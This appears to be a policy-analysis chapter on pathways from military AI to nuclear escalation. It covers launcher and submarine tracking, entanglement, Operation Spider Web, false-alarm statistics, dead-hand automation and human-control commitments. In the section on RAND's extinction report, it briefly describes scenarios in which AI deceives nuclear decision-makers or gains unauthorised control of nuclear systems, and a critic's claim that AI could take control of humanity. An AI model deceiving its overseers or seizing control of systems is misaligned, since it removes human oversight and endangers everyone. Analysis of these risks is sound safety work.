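Two nuclear states can drive one another towards war even if each runs a careful organisation. Escalation can begin far from either state's nuclear command, with a drone raid, a hacked satellite or a mistaken belief about what a rival's software can do. Some analysts therefore study escalation pathways, the sequences of events that lead from a failure, an act or a misreading to nuclear use. They look for the origins of these pathways in conventional forces, intelligence and cyber operations.

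Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that governments will probably never let machines decide on a launch. It warns that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines may already be making people more likely to choose war. If this is right, an assessor who inspects only NC3 could approve every component and still miss most of the risk.

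### What rivals believe

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's study for RAND, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), reports on three workshops that RAND held in California and Virginia in May and June 2017. RAND wanted to know how AI might strengthen or weaken the nuclear balance by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear weapons specialists, AI researchers and government officials.

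The first workshop began with political scenarios, on the premise that the future world order was easier to predict than the future of AI. Participants worked through four. In the first, the New START arms treaty collapsed and Russia gained a clear lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In the second, China built up to parity with Russia and the United States. In the third, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to force an invading Indian army to withdraw. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime launched nuclear attacks on South Korea, Japan and China. For each scenario, participants specified the missiles, sensors and command systems of the countries involved and looked for uses of AI that might interest their governments.

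Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but not on how. Geist and Lohn sort their views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that even advanced AI would fail to track an enemy's missiles or judge when to escalate, because there were too few data and decoys were too good. "Alarmists" thought that even software that barely worked could frighten a rival into building more weapons or striking first. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an opponent could fool AI, which might help or harm stability. A state would feel safer if it was sure it could hide its missiles from an enemy's software, but it might be tempted to attack if it thought the software would miss the attack.

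The study's main finding is that AI can be destabilising because of what rivals believe it can do. If a government thinks an opponent can track all its missile launchers, it has a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis, whether or not the tracking software works. Geist and Lohn suspect that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a fully effective one. One reason may be that a rival can ignore software it knows is useless and redesign its forces to counter software it knows works, but has to prepare for the worst when it is unsure.

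Their best evidence comes from Russia. In the early 2000s Moscow expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because Russian leaders had begun to doubt that the mobile missiles were safe. Russia would probably have to launch the Sarmat during an attack instead of riding it out, so the fear of being tracked seems to have pushed Russia towards a more dangerous posture. It is unclear how much of that fear concerned AI, since Russian leaders also worried about American missile defences and precision weapons. The workshops can't settle this either, because they recorded what American specialists thought rivals would believe.

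Governments might go to war over AI that does not exist yet. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every mental task. Leaders who believed that the first state to control AGI could dominate all the others would have a reason to attack a rival that was about to get it, especially if the rival could not credibly promise restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance, but leaders who mistakenly expected this would still have a reason to attack.

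### Finding a launcher and hitting it

Geist and Lohn's worked example is the mobile missile launcher, on which Russia and China rely heavily. A launcher can drive away after a sensor has spotted it, so the attacker has to cover every place it could have reached by the time a weapon lands. A launcher that travels at speed *v* for *t* minutes, in any direction, ends up somewhere inside a circle of radius *vt*. If each weapon destroys launchers within a distance *r*, the attacker needs at least

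(vt/r)²

weapons to cover the circle.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and each weapon has a destructive radius of 2.5 kilometres. After ten minutes, the launcher could be up to 5 kilometres away. The formula gives a minimum of four weapons, but the attacker would need seven because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps. After five minutes, the launcher could be no more than 2.5 kilometres away, and one weapon would be enough.

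RAND's own model, which also accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, shows the same dependence on time. If submarine-launched missiles took ten minutes to arrive, destroying one launcher would require three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. Only one or two nuclear cruise missiles would be needed if they were fired from close by. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use them is much more credible.

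AI could shorten the delay between spotting a launcher and firing at it, but it would not make the missile fly faster. Weapons that changed course in flight would help, though they would need extremely sophisticated guidance. An attacker with excellent tracking software would therefore still have to move weapons close to the launchers, where the opponent would probably notice them and might fear an imminent strike. Geist and Lohn see an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree not to deploy such weapons within a certain distance of one another's launchers, and inspectors could check compliance much more easily than they could check software.

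A disarming strike must also destroy nearly every launcher. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and that failures are independent. The chance of destroying all of them is about 60 per cent if there are 10 launchers, but only 0.6 per cent if there are 100, in which case five would survive on average. If the failures share a cause, such as a decoy that fools the software everywhere, the attacker might miss many more.

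### Whether AI could expose submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than truck-mounted missiles. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest that machine learning could search sensor data for signs of submarines and that uncrewed vessels could shadow or attack them. They also point out that a disarming strike would require the submarines' locations in real time, which limits what such software could achieve.

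The physical objection is that software cannot analyse a signal no sensor has picked up. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, and modern missile submarines make very little of it. Layers of water at different temperatures also bend sound away from the listener. AI could extend a sensor's range by picking out fainter engine noise, but covering a submarine's patrol area would still take a very large fleet of drones. If a submarine patrolled 1 million square kilometres and a drone could hear it from 5 kilometres away (again invented figures), covering the area would take about 13,000 drones. Doubling the range would cut this to about 3,200.

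An attacker could avoid the search by stationing drones outside a port to follow each submarine as it left. This would take far fewer drones, but they would have to keep up for weeks and report back without being lost. Reporting is difficult because underwater communication is so poor. Geist and Lohn explain that this is why Russia's Poseidon torpedo (then known as Status-6) needed a degree of autonomy.

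The defender can also respond. At RAND's second workshop, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because a state could use similar techniques to make its launchers look like something else. A state should also be able to play sounds that a classifier mistakes for a submarine. Participants in the third workshop thought attacking the sensors and the communications network would be simpler than attacking the AI.

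Together these objections make it unlikely that a large submarine fleet will suddenly become detectable in the next few years. The objections are weaker for Britain and France, which may have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time, so an attacker would need to find only that one. Countermeasures also protect submarines better than they reassure governments, because a navy that plays decoy sounds doesn't learn whether they have fooled the enemy, and its leaders may still fear that their submarines can be found.

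### From conventional automation to nuclear risk

Horowitz and colleagues divide the effects of automation on nuclear stability into three areas:

1. Early warning and command. Automation could identify threats sooner and deliver orders more reliably, but operators might not understand what the system was doing.
2. Delivery. A state might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or torpedoes, which hackers could interfere with and which might slip out of control. A regime that feared a coup might like such weapons because a few trusted people could control them.
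3. Conventional forces. Automation could help to find launchers and submarines, and it could give one side such an advantage in ordinary warfare that the other came to depend more on nuclear weapons.

Risk can also spread from one area to another. A state that fears for its second-strike capability has more reason to accept risky automation in its own nuclear forces. If one country built better conventional tracking software, its opponent might respond by automating part of its nuclear command. An inspector who looked only at the opponent's NC3 would find the dangerous automation but not the reason for it. The opponent would probably refuse to give up the automation while the threat remained.

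Most of the automation they had in mind followed hand-written rules. They thought machine learning was too easy to fool for use in nuclear operations, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to adopt it. General Cotton's 2025 plans for AI suggest at least some officials have since become more willing to adopt it.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) use the same division and concentrate on the non-nuclear area. They start from entanglement, the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. AI that makes a conventional or cyber attack on shared equipment look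 more likely to succeed also makes a nuclear misunderstanding more likely. They describe three ways military AI could then lead to escalation.

The most familiar route to escalation is compressed decision time. If software helps one side choose targets and coordinate strikes within minutes, the other side has only minutes to work out what is happening. After losing a shared communications satellite, officers with ten minutes to investigate might have to guess whether the attacker wanted to disrupt conventional operations, which they might have established in a day. The argument is plausible, but Chernavskikh and Palayer don't estimate how much time officers would lose in a crisis. The defender's software might also speed up the investigation, offsetting some of the lost time.

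AI could also mislead leaders through opaque recommendations. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish between tools that describe a situation, tools that predict what will happen and tools that recommend what to do. All three can promote escalation. A map that shows every enemy launcher in red may alarm a general without recommending anything. Prediction is reasonably safe when it depends on physics, such as where a missile will land, but much less safe when it depends on an enemy's intentions. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on intentions, and an officer who cannot see why the software predicts an attack has little basis for disputing the prediction.

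They add that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt. This is too sweeping, because engineers can set a classifier to give no answer when its score is middling. A better objection is that there have been too few nuclear crises to check whether it would withhold answers at the right times.

Their remaining concern is autonomy in weapons and sensors that could be used for counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear ones. More capable drones and targeting software could make a nuclear state fear losing its weapons unless it used them. The owner of the drones might also become bolder.

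### The same software in different crises

Whether any of this leads to nuclear use depends on the states involved. The table lists the main contextual factors that Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss.

| Factor | Escalation more likely | Escalation less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Missiles can leave within minutes (Russia, United States) | Warheads are usually stored apart from launchers (China, India) |
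| Declared policy | The state may use nuclear weapons first (Russia, United States) | The state promises not to (China, India) |
| Authority | One leader decides (France, Russia, United States) | A group may have to agree (China) |
| Nuclear forces | Small and of few types (India, North Korea, Pakistan) | Large and varied |
| Conventional forces | The state fears losing a conventional war | The state expects to hold its own |
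| Distance | Missiles between neighbours arrive quickly | Fallout from a strike on a neighbour could drift back |
| Scale | Several countries and regions are involved | The conflict stays between two states in one area |

A tool that falsely reported an imminent missile attack would be more dangerous in a country whose missiles were ready to fire than in one that first had to fit the warheads. Chernavskikh and Palayer also judge that large, varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become vulnerable. The calculation with 10 and 100 launchers is consistent with this judgement.

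The factors often conflict within one country. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first lowers the risk, but its worry about the survival of its forces raises it. The framework doesn't weight the factors, so two analysts could apply it to China and reach opposite conclusions.

AI can also change the context. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that China is building up its nuclear arsenal probably partly because it is concerned about American conventional weapons, which it expects to become increasingly autonomous. A larger arsenal might make China feel safer, but moving to launch on warning would cancel some of that benefit. An assessor who treated China's present posture as fixed would miss this effect, which could occur long before any crisis.

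### Operation Spider Web

In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia in an operation called Spider Web. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) uses the operation to show how an attack with conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces. The drones, which their makers had trained using AI, reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each and caused an estimated $7 billion in damage. Ukraine seems to have been targeting the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons.

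Wan, who also works at SIPRI, does not set out the route to nuclear use as a sequence. His account supports one like this:

| Step | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ukraine attacks bombers for conventional reasons | It did |
| The attack damages Russia's nuclear forces | It did, to some extent |
| Moscow decides that its nuclear forces were the target, or that a nuclear-armed state helped | Unclear, though Ukraine reportedly told neither Washington nor others in advance |
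| Moscow decides that its nuclear doctrine applies | Some Russian experts raised a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but there was no such clamour from officials |
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon | It did not |

If the sequence had continued, it would have been inadvertent escalation, since the attack was deliberate but would have affected Russia more than Ukraine intended. Russia's nuclear doctrine made the fourth step easier to imagine, because in 2024 Russia extended it to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed state. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the new version also puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and explicitly mentions drones.

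The case supports the view that NC3 is too narrow a subject. No review of Russian nuclear command would have examined a Ukrainian drone, and no agreement among nuclear states would have bound Ukraine. Wan also stresses that many such operations have little or no precedent, so the attacker and the target, or even two ministries in the same government, may disagree about how serious an attack is.

Wan's account of the raid is weaker as evidence about AI, because it does not show whether the raid would have failed without AI. He also exaggerates when he writes that the raid "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces. The raid did not damage the missiles in silos and submarines, which could have destroyed Ukraine many times over. His count of nuclear-capable bombers comes from the Russian website Pravda.ru and may not be reliable.

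### Hacking, fakery and weapons knowledge

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) considers other pathways. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report covers three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could put AI into its decision chain, AI could deceive the people who make the decision, or AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, most likely through their computer networks.

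People can also attack these networks, with or without AI. Geist and Lohn point out that a hacker could alter data before it reaches the software or on its way to the screen. The hacker would not have to reach a launch system. Wan writes that cyber operations in the Russia–Ukraine war have disrupted satellites and set off false missile alarms. A government that found an intruder in its warning network might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable the network. It might also tolerate a series of small intrusions, then decide that together they amounted to an attack.

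Older assessments could assume that few groups were able to mount serious cyberattacks, because an intrusion took a skilled team months of work. AI agents that can carry out long attacks with little help make that assumption unsafe. Isolated nuclear systems would still be hard to reach, but the ordinary military and commercial networks around them are more exposed. A particular danger is that a small group could carry out an attack and the victim could blame a nuclear-armed rival.

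Faked evidence could mislead leaders without any intrusion into nuclear command systems. RAND's report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to attack, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated sensor data. A faked launch order would be much harder to use because crews check the order's codes, so deceiving the person who can give a real order seems the greater risk.

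The crisis between India and Pakistan in 2025 involved a great deal of soft disinformation. After India attacked what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan, mainstream media on both sides broadcast AI-generated material about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. India's Chief of Defence Staff said countering fake news took up 15 per cent of the armed forces' time. Wan thinks such material could easily have led to a longer war. That is possible, but he gives no example of a commander or minister acting on it. The crisis is clearer evidence that false reports can take up officers' attention when they have little to spare.

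AI might also help a state or a group to build a nuclear weapon. This would take years and would increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war, whereas hacking and fakery affect a crisis already under way. Anthropic's tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration can measure only part of this risk. Besides knowledge, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply and which usually takes large industrial plants to make.

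### If every warhead exploded

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's work on extinction, described the method in the 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it using scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and the deliberate production of powerful greenhouse gases.

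In the nuclear scenario, Vermeer and his colleagues assumed that AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. Humanity is too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They considered the other two scenarios more serious extinction threats.

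This finding is about damage, in Kaplan and Garrick's terms. It does not show that AI is unlikely to cause a nuclear war, or that a war that killed billions would be tolerable. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war could start by accident, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, makes a similar point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It says that RAND's report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and that RAND denies they threaten extinction solely on the grounds that a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. The Observatory also objects that AI could take control of humanity without first killing everyone, then cause extinction slowly. This is a reasonable criticism of RAND's conclusion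 about extinction, but it has little bearing on the chance of nuclear war.

### How often states take a route

A pathway map shows that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it occurs. A detailed map can mislead readers about likelihood, because each added step makes the story more vivid but less likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that after a raid like Operation Spider Web there is a 1 in 5 chance that Moscow decides its nuclear forces were the target, and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance that it uses a nuclear weapon. The risk is then 1 in 500 for each raid. If the chances are instead 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000, the risk is 1 in 500,000. A map of the escalation pathway would be the same in both cases, and a single raid that ended without nuclear use is compatible with either.

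Counting the routes does not help much, because ten routes may all depend on the same unlikely decision by a president, or one short route may be more dangerous than the other nine together. Analysts also tend to map the steps towards escalation and leave out the points where a government could investigate, call its opponent or do nothing. A map also cannot show how much of the risk comes from AI, because conventional and nuclear forces shared satellites and bombers long before anyone added AI to them. Neither Wan nor Chernavskikh and Palayer estimate how much difference AI makes to the risk.

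Maps of escalation routes are more useful for choosing precautions. Wan wants nuclear-armed states to map escalation across air, land, sea, cyberspace, space and the information domain, and to involve states without nuclear weapons, as Ukraine's raid suggests they should. This could identify steps common to several routes. Keeping short-range weapons away from missile launchers, for example, would make a surprise attack harder whether the tracking software worked or the other side only feared that it did. A government could see the value of this precaution without knowing how likely either case was.

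## Weighing the safety that AI could add

A fair assessment compares a country's nuclear forces with and without a particular AI system. Refusing the system carries risks too, because officers may miss an attack or fail to explain a false alarm in time.

The comparison should also include other ways of getting the same benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a Washington workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists that February. They knew of no American guidance for comparing AI in NC3 with simpler technology or a change of doctrine. If the aim is to give the president more time, for example, alternatives to faster software include moving submarines away from an opponent's coast and not launching on warning.

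Software that reduces the number of errors can still make a system more dangerous, because people handle some errors better than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system produces 20 serious false alarms in ten years and officers mistake 1 in 1,000 of them for real. New software prevents 15 of these but adds 2 of an unfamiliar kind, and officers mistake 1 in 100 of those for real. The number of false alarms falls from 20 to 7, but the expected number mistaken for real rises from 0.02 to 0.025. If training made officers as good at spotting the new kind as the old, that expected number would fall to 0.007, and the software would clearly be worth having.

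### The case for using AI

US Strategic Command argues for AI mainly on the grounds of speed and information. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions, and he had earlier pointed to its value for secure communications. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, included AI in the modernisation of American nuclear forces in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Agahi explains that speed might help because satellites and radars are producing more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. She adds that software could detect unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and warn officers that the sensor was faulty.

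In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Earlier detection could give leaders more time before missiles land, and leaders who are sure that their forces will survive can wait for better evidence. Depp and Scharre want to combine the speed and precision of machines with human judgement and understanding of the wider situation. In June 2026 they told War on the Rocks that China's agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control was a valuable first step, but that much work remained.

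The workshop participants identified several benefits:

- predicting when equipment will need maintenance
- verifying who sent a message and whether the signal is genuine
- keeping forces operating when communications are cut
- combining satellite, sensor and human intelligence
- offsetting some of the biases of human analysts

The participants concluded that AI helps most when the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the output. These conditions are hardest to meet during an attack, so the case for AI is modest. The participants also counted rule-based early warning among the low-stakes uses, which is hard to reconcile with the false alarm that test data caused in 1979.

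### Missed attacks and false alarms

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more attacks. In an invented example, a classifier with a low threshold misses 1 attack in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100. With a high threshold, it misses 1 attack in 10 but gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 1,000,000.

How sensitive a warning system should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A country that relies on missiles in silos could lose most of its arsenal if it missed an attack, but a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate. Acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody intended. The United States has submarines at sea, so it has good reason to accept a somewhat higher chance of missing an attack in return for many fewer false alarms.

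Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but commanders decide how to use the improvement. They could detect the same share of attacks with fewer false alarms, or accept as many false alarms as before in order to look for fainter launches. Only the first option would make a mistaken launch less likely. An assessor therefore needs to know both how good the software is and what threshold commanders intend to use.

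### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

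| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Days with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, first detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Quiet period, better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, first detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

In 1,000,000 quiet days, the first detector would give about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. Cutting false alarms tenfold leaves about 10 for each real one, so officers should still doubt any warning. In the crisis, the same detector's alarms are usually real because attacks are a thousand times more likely. Political context can therefore matter more than the quality of the sensor.

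It is therefore important to judge the context correctly. If leaders think that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will consider an alarm 91 per cent likely to be real, but the correct figure is 9 per cent. The detector may also be less accurate in a crisis, when crews work longer hours and set up equipment in a hurry, as they did with the Moorestown radar in 1962. If false alarms became ten times as common, only about half of the alarms in a crisis would be real.

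*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A modern model given similar data could also overestimate the risk of an attack, which would make every alarm from a working sensor look more credible.

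An alarm's details are also evidence of whether it is real. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because it showed so few missiles. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of false alarms show five missiles or fewer but only 1 real attack in 1,000 would begin that way. In the crisis described above, an alarm showing five missiles would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being real. Software could do this calculation, but the figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess about an enemy's plans that no sensor can check.

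Depp and Scharre show how an alert's wording can hide such guesses. Software that detects a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the software has detected, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intent that depends on whether there is a crisis, an exercise or routine maintenance. Reporting only "fueling" lets officers add that context themselves.

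Depp and Scharre also ask whether the United States should require agreement between two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. In the quiet period, if two such detectors were as good as the first one and made entirely independent errors, an alarm from both would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, that probability would be only 9 per cent. Independent errors could therefore make a joint alarm more reliable than a large improvement in either detector would, though independence would be hard to demonstrate.

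### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Automation could also reassure leaders that their country would retaliate even if they were dead. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose in the 1980s, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Accounts by Depp and Scharre and by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it works like this:

1. Someone activates the system, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on the country's territory.
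3. If they detect one, the system checks for contact with the leadership and waits a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal comes, it passes the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter is only partly automated, because an officer still decides whether to launch. Russian officials said in 2011 that the system was ready for combat and in 2018 that it had been improved.

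Depp and Scharre report that the system's designers wanted to relieve leaders of the pressure to decide quickly on incomplete information. If leaders trust the system to ensure retaliation, they have less reason to launch on warning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds would not trigger it, since its sensors respond to explosions. But an accidental nuclear explosion at the same time as a communications failure could look like an attack that had killed the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then have launch authority and might know little about what had happened.

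Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave too little time to respond, and that a first strike might disable American nuclear command before anyone ordered retaliation. They argued again in 2024 for an American dead hand.

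Depp and Scharre reply that strengthening the American second-strike force would be safer. But more submarines would not fully answer Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because a surviving submarine still needs an order to fire. The United States would also need communications that could survive an attack. AI could help by rerouting messages, which Hruby and Miller thought would probably be stabilising.

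Another alternative is to give human commanders authority to launch in specified circumstances. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various forms, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An officer might abuse that authority but could also notice that an apparent attack made no sense. Advocates of an American dead hand have to show that it would be better than resilient communications and delegation together, and they cannot do that just by citing the fear of a disabled command system.

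In *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 ChinaTalk interview, two former US officials who had worked on nuclear arms control discussed why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

Automation also makes errors harder to stop. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear launch could not be undone. A hacker might also try to trigger an automated launch system or disable it before an attack.

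In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny funds to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre saw a precedent for the bill in a 1980s law that required a human decision in strategic missile defence. They wanted the Pentagon to reject dead-hand systems explicitly, since its policy of keeping a human in the loop seemed only to imply that it rejected them.

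### Testing automated threats on British MPs

A state might automate nuclear launch to win a confrontation it had started. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel pressures the other to swerve. Similarly, a leader might make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer programmed to act regardless of the consequences.

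*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments. The first involved 800 British citizens in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

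In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each citizen read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automation, in percentage points, in the first public survey and among MPs.

| Response | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
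| Willingness to defy the threat | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The second public survey left out the blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

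The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent without automation and 39.1 per cent with it, but automation made them less willing to defy Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

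*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, oversimplifies the results of a survey of MPs and the public. It reports that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. But automation did not measurably increase credibility among the MPs, who are closer to real decisions than the public is.

The experiment also removed one of the main obstacles to such a threat, the suspicion that it is a bluff. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, NATO governments might doubt this, since any leader would hesitate to give up control of nuclear weapons. The results come from a single country and an imagined crisis, so they are better evidence that an aggressive leader might be tempted to automate than of how much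 he would gain from it.

They do not support Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. The system Lowther and McGiffin propose would retaliate after an attack on the United States, but the one in the experiment would start a nuclear war over the use of conventional weapons. The experiment's system would also act when it detected missiles or aircraft, rather than an explosion. A false detection could therefore lead directly to a nuclear strike, without the human decision that remains in Perimeter.

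### Whether leaders would use the extra time to think

Armed forces might use the time that AI saves to act faster instead of deliberating longer. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that software meant to give people more time to decide could instead give them less, by encouraging quick decisions and speeding up the conflict.

The use of AI in conventional war gives some reason for concern. Agahi reports that AI greatly reduced the time the US military needed to find targets during the 2026 war against Iran. She warns against relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them, and cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. One strike cannot show how officers usually spent the time they saved, but it does show that faster targeting does not guarantee careful checking.

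In a conventional campaign, commanders largely set their own pace, so they can easily use time saved by software to carry out more strikes. In missile warning, the flight time of the missiles sets the deadline. In the timetable given earlier, the president has about six minutes to decide. If software saved three minutes during assessment and briefing, he could have nine without delaying the launch order. He would lose that benefit only if he decided sooner than he had to or if planners set an earlier deadline.

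A government can protect the extra minutes by keeping the deadline fixed and requiring officers to use the time for specific checks, such as calling the radar sites. Exercises could show whether this works. If officers with the software reach the same conclusion three minutes earlier and make no extra checks, the software has not added any deliberation. The requirement answers the objection for early warning, provided the government enforces it, but not for software that speeds up attacks.

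An assessment also has to include the decision time that an opponent loses. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies of American military AI, according to Al Bayan's Arabic summary, *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*. The researchers feared that Beijing's time to decide in a nuclear crisis could shrink from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, and that China would have to choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal.

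The 90-second figure reflects a fear rather than a measurement, but that fear could still push China towards launch on warning, which would make a Chinese false alarm more dangerous for Americans. If the same American network both warned of attacks and helped to find Chinese launchers, the few extra minutes it gave Washington might not be worth that added danger.

Riding out an attack would give the president more time than the software in this example would, at the risk of losing the missiles in silos. A government unwilling to take that risk has a stronger reason to want better warning software, and more to lose if the software is wrong.

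## Whether people in the chain catch a machine's errors

All the approaches described so far rely on people to catch some of a machine's errors, but they differ on how many. Depp and Scharre expect human judgement to make up for much of what software lacks. Hruby and Miller doubt that officers would have time to reach an independent answer, and Saltini and Pan think a promise of human control guarantees very little. The disagreement matters because human control is the main safeguard governments have publicly promised.

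### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, it covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

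The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information a leader would base that decision on.

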